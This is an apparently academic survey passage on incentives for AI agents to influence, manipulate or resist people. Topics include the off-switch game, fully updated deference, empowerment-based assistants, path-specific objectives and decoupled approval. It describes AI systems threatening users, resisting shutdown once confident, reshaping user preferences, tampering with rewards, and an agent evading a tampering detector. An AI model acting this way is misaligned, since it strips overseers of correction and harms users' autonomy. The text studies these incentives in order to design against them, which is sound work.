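One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines unless the other team's user withholds honest feedback. The user does best by giving in, so the other assistant never learns what its user wants and can't work towards it. Making the threatened user's assistant uninfluenceable would not prevent this, because that property concerns only the assistant's own actions and the interference comes from another assistant.

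Ward and colleagues propose a shared value prior, a built-in assumption that people want similar things. What the other user says then gives the threatening assistant information about its own user, and a threat would destroy that information. They find that the assumption removes the incentive to threaten in this game if the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18. Making 50 of each type always scores 50, while making 90 of type one scores 90θ, which is better only when θ is above 5/9. If the users prefer different types and their values differ by less than 1/18, both values must lie between 4/9 and 5/9, so both users do best with 50 of each, which the assistant can discover only by letting the other user speak freely.

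Ward (2022) wrote an informal version under the same title, in which the assistant poisons the other user instead of making a threat. This version adds the result that if a manipulator can make its targets behave in any way it likes, and doesn't care which target behaves in which way, an observer can learn nothing about their preferences from their behaviour. An observer who can't rule out manipulation loses information even when none has taken place.

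The shared value prior has several weaknesses, most of which Ward and colleagues list themselves. People may not want similar things. An assistant may gain more from controlling another user's answer than from hearing it, and one that values the information too much might interrogate that user. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the protection is temporary at best, because once an assistant has learned all it can about its own user, it no longer needs to listen to other users and can start manipulating them.

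Ward agreed and said he wasn't sure he endorsed the assumption. He suggested that an assistant might stay uncertain longer if its user were also uncertain, or if the model allowed preferences to change. According to the results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a user who is still learning would only delay the problem, because the observer's uncertainty shrinks as the user learns.

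## Reasons to leave people's options open, and reasons to close them

An agent that learns from people may gain by biasing what it learns, but it may also gain by letting them decide for themselves. If a person knows something about what they want that the agent doesn't, their free choice can keep the agent from making a serious mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this idea.

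### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot's goal is to maximise that person's utility, but only the person knows U. The robot has three choices. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch or otherwise bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

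Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its choices have these expected values:

acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switching itself off: 0

waiting for an informed person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is best because the person allows the action only when it is good. More generally, let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is then

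Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

which is 6 in this example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person is rational, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected result of someone who uses it well.

The robot gains from waiting only if the person's decision depends on U. If the person flips a coin, waiting is worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot does better to switch itself off. A person who is too frightened to refuse allows every action, so waiting is worth −2, and a dead person can't answer. The robot therefore has a reason to keep people alive, informed and free to refuse, even though its objective contains no rule about protecting them.

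Who knows more also matters. Suppose the robot can see what the action is worth and the person knows only the odds. The person would switch the robot off, for a result of 0, while the robot could get 6 by acting only when the action was good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a fully informed AI never needs to defer, and that an AI can have new incentives to disable its switch when each side sees only part of the situation.

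### When the robot stops deferring

Now suppose the robot has become sure that the action is worth +10, and the person wrongly switches it off one time in ten. Waiting is worth 9 on average and acting is worth 10, so the robot acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is certain of what the person wants has no reason to tolerate these mistakes. They argue that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch.

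The table shows how tolerance for mistakes falls as the robot becomes more confident. It assumes the person is equally likely to make the wrong decision about a good action and a bad one.

| Probability that the action is worth +10 and not −20 | Acting at once | Waiting for a person who makes no mistakes | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
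| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the first row, the robot switches itself off once the error rate passes 43 per cent. In the other rows it goes ahead without permission.

For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C),

where π′(U) measures how quickly the person becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the person's interventions were as random as lightning strikes.

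Later work supports the same two conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the original results also hold for robots that learn preferences with real machine-learning models. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) finds that a robot has less incentive to defer to a person who may be irrational. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the incentive disappears if an agent treats its goal as settled and regards human intervention as mere interference.

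Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that ignores good evidence about what people want can't choose useful actions. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

They also note that, in their model, the person is the robot's only source of information. If the person in the first example makes the wrong decision one time in ten, waiting is worth 4.6. A robot that could disable its switch, find out the answer elsewhere and then decide would get 6, minus any loss from finding out. It would therefore disable the switch if that loss were less than 1.4.

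### Fully updated deference

A robot that keeps learning also needs people's decisions less. If it faces the same choice a hundred times and the person's wants stay the same, it can reuse the first answer every time after that. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the general problem "fully updated deference". *updated deference* sets out the argument.

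Suppose an AI is unsure which of several objectives is right, but believes that people's actions reflect the right one. When its programmers try to shut it down, it concludes that its current guess is wrong. It also expects people to achieve the right objective fairly well without it, so it accepts shutdown. But it could instead refuse, study people until it knows the right objective, and then pursue that objective itself.

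*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an AI that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, the programmer reacts with alarm, which rules those out and leaves the other two possibilities equally likely. The value of 0.8 for shutdown in the table is invented.

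| What the AI does next | Expected share of the best possible result |
|---|---|
| Makes only red paperclips, or only yellow staples | 0.5 |
| Makes half of each | 0.5 |
| Accepts shutdown and leaves the rest to people | 0.8 |
| Refuses, finds out which is right, then makes it | 1, minus the cost of finding out |

The AI does better by accepting shutdown than by guessing, and the advantage grows with the number of possibilities, since a guess among a thousand has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. But it does better still by finding out which possibility is right, unless that takes too many resources. The result is disastrous for people, who want neither paperclips nor staples. The AI can resist shutdown before it has finished learning, because it can foresee that it will later know enough to do without people.

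Designers might try to make the AI believe that it can't learn the right objective by watching people. *updated deference* argues that this would also remove its reason to defer, because the AI defers only if it thinks people's behaviour reflects the right objective, which makes that behaviour evidence about the objective. Uncertainty that no evidence could resolve wouldn't help either, because the AI would then pursue a fixed average of the possible objectives.

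Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, replied to this argument in the Astral Codex Ten post. He objects that the AI in the example is certain of something false, because it assigns zero probability to anything people actually want. An AI that considered a wider range of possibilities would keep asking permission and acting cautiously. He also says that "keep observing" is an action the AI can announce. If observing might do harm, for instance by blocking a railway line, the AI has a reason to let people stop it. Russell thinks small errors may be tolerable too, since an AI whose objective gave people 99.9 per cent of the best possible result would probably still do much better for them than they could alone.

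Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops looking for evidence when more evidence isn't worth the time and resources needed to get it, which can happen while the AI is still uncertain. He expects any learning rule that people can now write down to leave the AI with an objective far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that served people well, but that AI still wouldn't let them switch it off or edit the rule.

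According to the post, the main disagreement is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. The examples of heroin and of means mistaken for ends give some support to Yudkowsky, because in both the learner reaches a bad objective from plentiful, accurate data. They don't show that every learning rule would fail. But even if Russell is right about the outcome, an AI that has learned all it can from people no longer needs their choices as information. It would then leave them free only to the extent that its learned objective gives weight to their freedom.

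*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* points out that nobody knows how to build this kind of uncertainty into a system trained entirely by deep learning. Russell replies that this is a limit of one method, and that systems such as the game-playing program AlphaZero already combine learned parts with conventional search.

### Testing people to learn what they want

Wanting information can also give an agent a reason to treat people badly. In the first example, learning the action's value raises the robot's expected result from 0 to 6. Suppose the robot can either ask the person, who answers wrongly one time in ten, or stage an emergency that always reveals the right answer but harms the person by 1. The robot stages the emergency, because its expected result is 5, compared with 4.6 for asking.

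Difficult choices often reveal more than easy ones. For example, a forced choice between a job and a marriage reveals far more about someone than a choice between two teas. Jessica Taylor noted about the heroin model that people can reveal which situation they prefer when they have some control over which one occurs. An agent could therefore arrange dilemmas for people to learn what they prefer. It would count their distress as a drawback, but it would rely on its current estimate of how much they mind, which may be wrong.

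Yudkowsky says the AI's best course is to "extract all the tangled info from the humans" and then act without them. An agent that does this needs people to make revealing choices for a time, but it has no reason to make those choices pleasant beyond the weight its objective already places on people's comfort.

### Removing the choices an agent can't fulfil

Many objectives measure how often a system gives people what they choose. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of ten options, and the system can supply four of them. The system can raise its score by learning to supply more of the options or by removing the six it can't supply.

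| | Choices the agent fulfils | Options the person can get, if nobody else supplies the other six | Options the person can get, if someone else does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full menu | 40% | 4 | 10 |
| Menu cut to four | 100% | 4 | 4 |

Removing options from the menu may do no harm. A restaurant that crosses out the dishes it has run out of saves its customers time. But if another supplier offers the six missing options and the agent hides them, the person loses options they could have had. The agent's score is the same in both cases. The agent also scores no higher for offering four options than for offering one, so if the four differ in cost, it may keep only the cheapest.

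An agent can also keep every option available but steer people towards requests that are easier to fulfil. Suppose a travel assistant successfully books 95 per cent of package holidays but only 60 per cent of trips that customers plan themselves. If a fifth of its customers want packages, it succeeds 67 per cent of the time. If it persuades more customers to want packages, raising their share to four fifths, it succeeds 88 per cent of the time without getting better at booking either kind of trip.

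Predictable people are also easier to serve. An assistant that orders lunch before its user asks will be right a quarter of the time if the user chooses evenly among four meals, and nine times in ten if the user orders the same meal nine days in ten. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) expect systems that seek human approval to simplify people's goals in this way, because working out the long-term effects of more complicated goals takes a lot of computation.

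Finally, an agent can make it harder for people to act on a change of mind. Suppose a subscription service gains one point for each month that a customer stays, and 5 per cent of customers decide to leave each month, so the average customer stays for 20 months. If the service makes cancelling so awkward that only a fifth of those customers manage it each month, the rate of leaving falls to 1 per cent and the average stay rises to 100 months. This differs from preference lock-in, where the agent keeps serving a person's old preference, because here the person may be aware of the new preference but have no practical way to act on it.

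### Contentment with a narrower menu

The person with four options may say after a year that they are perfectly happy with them. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that adjust to what is possible. The title refers to the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare consists of satisfied wants, the fox loses nothing by going without grapes. Elster objected that the fox stopped wanting the grapes because it couldn't have them, so its lack of desire can't justify keeping them out of reach.

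This makes satisfaction weak evidence that having fewer options has helped someone. Suppose that people who benefit from having fewer options report being content 90 per cent of the time, and people who have merely got used to it do so 70 per cent of the time. If a person is equally likely to be in either group, a report of contentment raises the probability that they benefited from 50 per cent to only about 56 per cent.

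Restoring the missing options would be more informative. Elster argued that if a person is free to do something and free not to do it, necessity can't explain why they want to do it. If someone keeps choosing from the same four options when all ten are available, they have probably learned what they like, but if they return to the other six, they had probably just resigned themselves to going without. This test is unavailable once an agent has removed the options.

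A feeling of control has a similar weakness. Mitelut and colleagues review psychological research on the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions. According to one leading theory, people have this feeling when an action has the result they predicted. Someone who chooses option three and gets it will feel in control, even if the agent made them want option three.

### Measuring how much a person's choices matter

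If neither satisfaction nor a feeling of control is reliable, designers could reward an agent for the options people actually have. The usual measure is empowerment, which is how much a person's actions can affect what happens later. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005.

The definition uses mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let A be the person's action, S′ the later state of the world and s the present state. Then

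empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where the maximum is over all the ways the person could distribute their choices among the available actions. If each action leads to one definite result, this equals log₂ of the number of different results, measured in bits. Someone with a choice of two doors that lead to different places has 1 bit. If both doors lead to the same room, the person has 0 bits, although they still have two actions.

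Recent experiments mostly use effective empowerment, which is calculated from the person's actual choices instead of taking the maximum. The difference matters for the menu with ten options. In the table, the person still chooses each option equally often and gets nothing when they choose an unavailable one.

| | Different results | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full menu, with the other six available elsewhere | 10 | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
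| Full menu, with the other six unavailable anywhere | 5 | 2.32 bits | 1.77 bits |
| Menu cut to four | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Empowerment and effective empowerment both penalise an agent that hides six options the person could have got elsewhere, unlike the count of fulfilled choices. If the six are unavailable everywhere, removing them from the menu lowers empowerment slightly, because the person can no longer choose to get nothing. But it raises effective empowerment, because more than half of the person's choices had led to that same failure.

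### Assistants that maximise empowerment

An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment tries to ensure that their actions have large and distinct effects, and it doesn't need to infer what they want. Yuqing Du and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a method called AvE (assistance via empowerment), which estimates empowerment by simulating random actions and measuring how widely the final states vary.

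Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a method for more complicated settings. Their system learns to predict future states in two ways, once with knowledge of the person's current action and once without it. The assistant's reward is, up to a constant,

log [P(future state | present state, person's action) / P(future state | present state)].

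The reward is high when knowing what the person did makes the actual future much easier to predict. The assistant plans over many steps, so it can also act now to give the person more influence later.

In one test, a simulated person has to reach a goal in a grid while the assistant moves obstacles. With two obstacles, the new method learned more slowly than AvE but eventually did about as well. With more obstacles, the new method did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

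The other test used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare meals together. A program trained to imitate human players took the person's role. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | New method | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
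| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method beat the random assistant by 21 to 40 per cent. In the ring-shaped kitchen, its assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a second pot was almost full. But the method that infers rewards did no better than random assistance in two kitchens and barely better in the third, so the comparison is weak evidence of how empowerment would fare against a good method of inference. None of the tests involved real people.

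Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and what people want. If J is the average reward the person gets and E is their effective empowerment, then

J ≥ (e/β)√E,

where e is the mathematical constant and β measures how consistently the person chooses better actions. More empowerment therefore raises the minimum reward that the theorem guarantees. The proof requires a long enough horizon, a world in which every state is reachable, and a particular even spread of possible goals across those states. The guarantee applies to the average over all those goals, so a person with one particular goal could still do badly.

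*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extends the approach to assistants built on language models. Such an assistant completes the obvious, general parts of a task, and it can learn to do so without data about people's preferences.

### Several people and their competing options

Giving one person more options can take options away from others. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms, leaving everyone else fewer times to meet. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect on bystanders in a simulated five-by-five grid. A user and a bystander each move towards their own goals, while an assistant moves boxes that may block their paths. The researchers say the assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that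 acts at random.

The researchers compared an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment with one that infers the user's goal and works towards it. The table gives the percentage of 100 randomly generated layouts in which each assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
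| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box at any time | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Most of these figures are hard to interpret. The paper counts any fall in empowerment, however small, so an assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to harm them would score about 50 per cent. The 96 per cent figure is clearer, because that assistant almost always left the bystander worse off. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The assistant that maximised empowerment calculated the user's prospects assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

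It still harmed bystanders in some layouts. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. Another left a box trapping the bystander in a corner, because moving it would not have helped the user.

The researchers also tried maximising the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The method requires someone to decide how much weight each person gets, and the assistant needs to know what actions each bystander can take.

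A simple sum also permits large inequalities. If one plan gives two people 6 bits and 0 bits, and another gives them 3 bits and 2 bits, the first has the higher total. Adding the square roots instead would favour the second plan, by 3.15 to 2.45. In 2025, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed an objective that combines people's long-term power while penalising inequality. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also describes an objective meant to combine power fairly across people and over time. Its measure of power uses a model of human behaviour, which can include what people know about the AI's actions and what they expect others to do. This improves on counting reachable states, because a person may gain little from an option they don't know about, but the result depends on whether the model of people is right.

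### Agency preservation as a separate goal

Mitelut and colleagues make a broader case for protecting people's options. They argue that an AI can do what people intend and still leave them with less and less control, because it also influences what they intend. They propose making the preservation of human agency a separate part of the AI's objective. They use "agency" to mean a person's future ability to choose among valuable goals and achieve them. This is close to the economist Amartya Sen's view that well-being includes what people are able to do as well as what they actually do.

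Formally, the person has goals g₁, g₂, …, and f(g) measures how much a goal contributes to long-term well-being, taking into account how achievable the goal is. The total, F = Σ f(gᵢ), measures the person's agency. The AI chooses the action that maximises expected human approval plus a term for the person's agency after the action.

With a simple sum, a gain in one goal can offset the loss of others. Suppose three goals are worth 5, 4 and 3. An action that raises the first to 14 and destroys the other two increases the total from 12 to 14. When a goal becomes less valuable, the paper therefore multiplies its value by a weight ζ, which is meant to penalise the loss.

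As written, the formula would lead the AI to prefer destroying a goal to damaging it. Suppose ζ is −10 and an action raises the first goal to 14, halves the second from 4 to 2 and leaves the third at 3. The score is 14 − 20 + 3 = −3. If the action instead destroys the second goal, ζ multiplies zero and the score is 14 + 0 + 3 = 17. Applying the penalty to the amount of value lost would fix this flaw and fit the paper's stated aim of protecting goals from being traded away.

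The paper also simulates how options might disappear. A person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. When only random outside influences change how much the person values each action, the person keeps choosing all four about equally often over 10,000 steps. The researchers then add an AI that recommends the action it predicts the person will value most and slightly raises that action's value. Each nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but the person ends up choosing only one action.

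A small nudge can have this effect because random influences largely cancel out. If they move a value up or down by 1 unit at each step, the value typically changes by about 100 units in total after 10,000 steps. A nudge of 0.005 that always goes the same way adds up to 50 over the same 10,000 steps. The AI also recommends an action more as the action's value rises, which raises the value further. Basing recommendations only on the person's starting values reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A fixed limit on how far the AI could change any value preserved more of the options.

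The simulation shows that a weak but consistent influence can outweigh a much stronger random one, but the researchers built that influence into the model, so the result doesn't show that real assistants have it. They also say that optimising for human intent necessarily leads to the loss of agency. Their argument for this is conceptual, and the simulation can't establish that claim.

### What a count of options leaves out

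Empowerment counts all distinguishable results equally. A choice among 1,000 kinds of toothpaste is worth almost 10 bits, while a choice between having an operation or not is worth 1 bit. An agent that maximizes empowerment and could provide only one of these choices would provide the toothpaste. Mitelut and colleagues avoid this by counting only goals that promote well-being, but then someone has to decide which goals those are.

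People also close off options deliberately. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. Nobody would want an assistant to obstruct them for that reason. The woman who asks her assistant to refuse any future orders for unhealthy food is also trying to reduce her options. An agent that maximised empowerment would have a reason to ignore her request.

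Some options give a person power over others. Letting a landlord evict tenants at will gives the landlord more options and the tenants fewer. Combining everyone's empowerment fairly may deal with the clearest cases, but the agent's owner decides whose empowerment counts. Myers and colleagues note that reversing the sign of the objective produces an agent that minimises a person's influence, and someone could use such an agent against political opponents.

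An agent that maximises effective empowerment can still gain by changing what people want, because this measure depends on how people actually choose. Someone who always watches thrillers has 0 bits of effective empowerment. The agent could raise this to 2 bits by making them choose evenly among four genres, even if they were happy with thrillers. It would have a similar reason to unsettle the preferences of anyone who knows what they want.

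The version with the maximum depends only on what people could do, so changing their desires has no direct effect on it. But what people do may still affect the agent's later scores, because it can change their later options. Suppose a person has 6 bits of empowerment with the agent's help and 4 bits without it, and that a working off switch accounts for 0.1 of the 6 bits. Removing the switch would lower the agent's score by 0.1 bits at each step, while the person pressing it would lower the score by 2 bits at each later step. The agent would therefore score highest if the switch worked and the person never wanted to press it.

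## Designs that remove the reason to influence people

An agent that maximises people's options can still gain by changing what they want to do with those options. Some designs therefore change how the agent is scored, so that its own effect on people no longer raises its score. The agent can still respond to what people want.

### Predicting clicks from the user's original opinions

To cut the path that runs through the user's opinions in the recommender diagram, Everitt and colleagues suggest that designers train a separate model of the user's preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts:

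posts → predicted clicks ← model of the user's original opinions

The posts can still change the user's opinions, but those changes don't affect the score, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive over those opinions. It does have an incentive to influence predicted clicks, so it still chooses posts that suit the user.

With the invented click rates from the earlier example, a model of the original, calm user predicts 0.3 for inflammatory posts and 0.4 for neutral ones when agitation raises clicks, so the recommender switches to neutral posts. When mood has no effect on clicks, the model predicts 0.6 for inflammatory posts, so the recommender keeps showing them and agitating the user.

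The predictions have to describe users as they were before the posts influenced them. In ordinary records, people who click on a tenth inflammatory post have already read nine. If engineers train the model on those records, it learns the agitated user's click rate of 0.6, and the incentive to influence users returns. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the service offered it individually.

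The diagram implies two further gaps. If the service adds up predicted clicks over as many posts as it can show, the recommender still gains by making the user reluctant to leave. And a model that never changes will keep showing posts that suit tastes the user has outgrown. Retraining it every month would fix this second problem, but this month's posts would then affect next month's score, so an agent with a horizon longer than a month would again have a reason to shape the user.

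### Delicate and robust parts of the world

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this idea into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They divide the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S. Something is delicate if designers would struggle to write a reward for it and an agent could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs.

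Designers may be unable to write a suitable reward for several reasons. There may be no ethical way to rank political views. The law may forbid the reward; for example, a trading program that deliberately moves a market price may be illegally manipulating the market. The reward may also be impossible to enforce. If the delicate part is the program that calculates the reward, an agent that alters it might also remove the penalty for doing so.

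The method changes only the model in which the designers score the agent's actions, not the world. The designers draw a causal influence diagram and assume some policy π for the agent's later decisions, so that only the present decision is left to analyse. They delete the arrows from the agent's actions to Z, and those from S to Z, because the agent could otherwise influence Z through S. They keep the arrows out of Z, so people's opinions still affect the reward. Finally, they set Z to the values it would have had if the agent had taken some default action ā.

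If U is the total reward and Z_a is the delicate state as it would develop after action a, the two ways of scoring an action are

ordinary score of a = E[U given a, π and Z_a]

path-specific score of a = E[U given a, π and Z_ā].

Subtracting the default action's score leaves only the part of action a's effect that does not pass through the delicate state. The subtraction takes the same amount from every action, so it does not change which action is best.

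Designers can supply the missing values of Z in three ways. The most principled is to simulate a policy they trust and see how Z develops under it. If they can't simulate the whole system, they can write a rule for how Z usually changes, or hold Z at its present value. In each case, the values must not depend on the agent's present action. If designers used the values that the agent's own behaviour produces, the method would be ordinary reinforcement learning.

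When a decision has effects over several steps, no experiment can measure the path-specific score directly. Suppose a recommendation makes a user more loyal, and loyal users read more and change their opinions. To calculate the score, designers have to count visits using the loyalty that the recommendation caused, but work out opinions using the loyalty the user would have had in the default case. No real user can be in both conditions, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions about causes.

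### The agent that barges a person off the path

The paper's simplest example is an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push the person into the river, which gives no reward itself but clears the short route. The person's position is the delicate state, and the designers hold it at its present value.

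| Plan | Ordinary score | Path-specific score | Score with a penalty of 11 for barging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Barge, then take the short way | 10 | 0 | −1 |

An ordinary agent pushes the person out of the way to take the short path. In the altered model, the person stays on the path even after being pushed, so the short path remains blocked and the agent takes the long one. A penalty for pushing would also work, but the designers would have to think of it and decide how large to make it. That is easy in the river example and much harder when the agent could influence someone's political views.

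The agent still responds to changes that it did not seek. In a second version, it takes a random action 10 per cent of the time, so it sometimes barges the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short way, because the person is already in the river. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty included. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that people often want this flexibility. But an agent with no incentive to influence the person's position also has no reason to pull the person out of the water.

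### The recommender experiment

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested the method in a simulated news service built by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on what they see start to visit more often, and every user becomes more interested in the kinds of article the service shows them. Small neural networks learn to predict what users will like, and copies of the best networks replace the worst every ten steps. Without any remedy, the service gradually attracts predictable users and makes their tastes more predictable.

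The researchers treated tastes as delicate and loyalty as robust, because a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They changed only the score used to select which networks survive. One version counted clicks as though users still had their starting tastes. Another used the tastes that random recommendations would have produced, and a third assumed that each user comes to like their favourite topic slightly more at every step.

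In 100 runs of 2,000 steps, each with a different random seed, all three versions slowed the drift in tastes by similar amounts, though the one with random recommendations did slightly better. Compared with the unmodified system, accuracy was similar, loyalty drifted at about the same rate, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

Tastes still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them, because these simulated users always come to like what they see. Accurate recommendations changed tastes faster, since an accurate system shows the same topics repeatedly. An earlier remedy moved the networks between groups of users at each step. This slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it also made the networks more accurate.

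### Planning with the current reward function

When people can update an agent's reward function, the agent may gain by influencing the update. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that such an agent should judge imagined futures by the reward function it has now. Let Θ_t be the reward function in force at step t. An agent planning at step k then replaces

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t) with Σ R(S_t; Θ_k).

An agent that judges future outcomes by its current reward function gains nothing from switching to one that gives everything the maximum score. But Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, show that such an agent still has a reason to protect its current function if it expects a new one to change what it does later. They therefore describe a second version of the agent, which plans as though it will keep following the current function even if somebody changes it.

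They compare these agents in a small grid with rocks, diamonds and a user. People want diamonds, but the agent's first reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on two special squares.

| Agent | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it receives | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
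| Uses the current function and plans for later changes | Avoids the user and the special squares, and collects rocks |
| Uses the current function and ignores later changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The last agent neither seeks nor resists the correction. It can waste effort, for instance by pushing rocks into the goal area and then removing them after an update. It also won't protect its reward function from accidents, so designers have to decide whether protection or easy correction matters more.

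The proof assumes that the reward function scores only states of the world and has no direct effect on the world. The assumption of no direct effect would fail if other agents could inspect the function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. This assumption fails more often when the function represents a person's preferences, since people act on what they want. An agent can then change someone's wants to change what they do. It can also keep a person attached to their current wants, as with influenced Bob.

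An agent that plans with its current reward function can still feed that function false information, for example by holding a picture in front of a camera. To address this, Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's proposal to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. A fake picture then doesn't increase the reward if the agent knows it is fake. But the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent may find beliefs that the function misinterprets.

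### Rating a different action from the one taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant may learn to turn the user into someone who gives high ratings. The paper's remedy separates the action that might affect the user from the action that the user rates.

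At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other as a possible action in the present situation. Training makes the rated action more or less likely according to the rating. The supervisor is meant to take long-term consequences into account, so the agent maximises only the immediate rating.

Suppose a supervisor rates honest work 1 and tampering 0, and tampering adds 10 to the agent's next rating. The agent currently chooses each half the time.

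| | Average rating for work | Average rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Agent rated on the action it takes | 1 | 10 |
| Agent rated on a separate action | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With separate actions, tampering raises both averages equally, and work keeps its true advantage of 1. The general proof uses the same cancellation. If δ(s, k) is the true approval of action k in situation s and c is the amount that tampering adds, the expected training update is

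E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k|s)].

The factor ∇log π(k|s) is the direction in which to adjust the policy to make k more likely. Its average is zero, so the last term disappears.

The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw, records the feedback. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the recorded feedback became badly wrong, and the average true reward.

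| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of a separate action (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
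| True rewards that the blocks cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is a rough estimate of how often agents move them by accident. Separating the actions brought one agent down to that level. Much of the improvement over ordinary training came before the separation, when the agents began to maximise immediate approval. In these tests, all approval ratings came from a program trained on true rewards, not from people, so the short horizon may not explain all of that earlier improvement.

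The detector's failure shows why the researchers wanted to remove the incentive. It had caught every new case of tampering by an ordinary agent, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and evaded it in 46 per cent of episodes.

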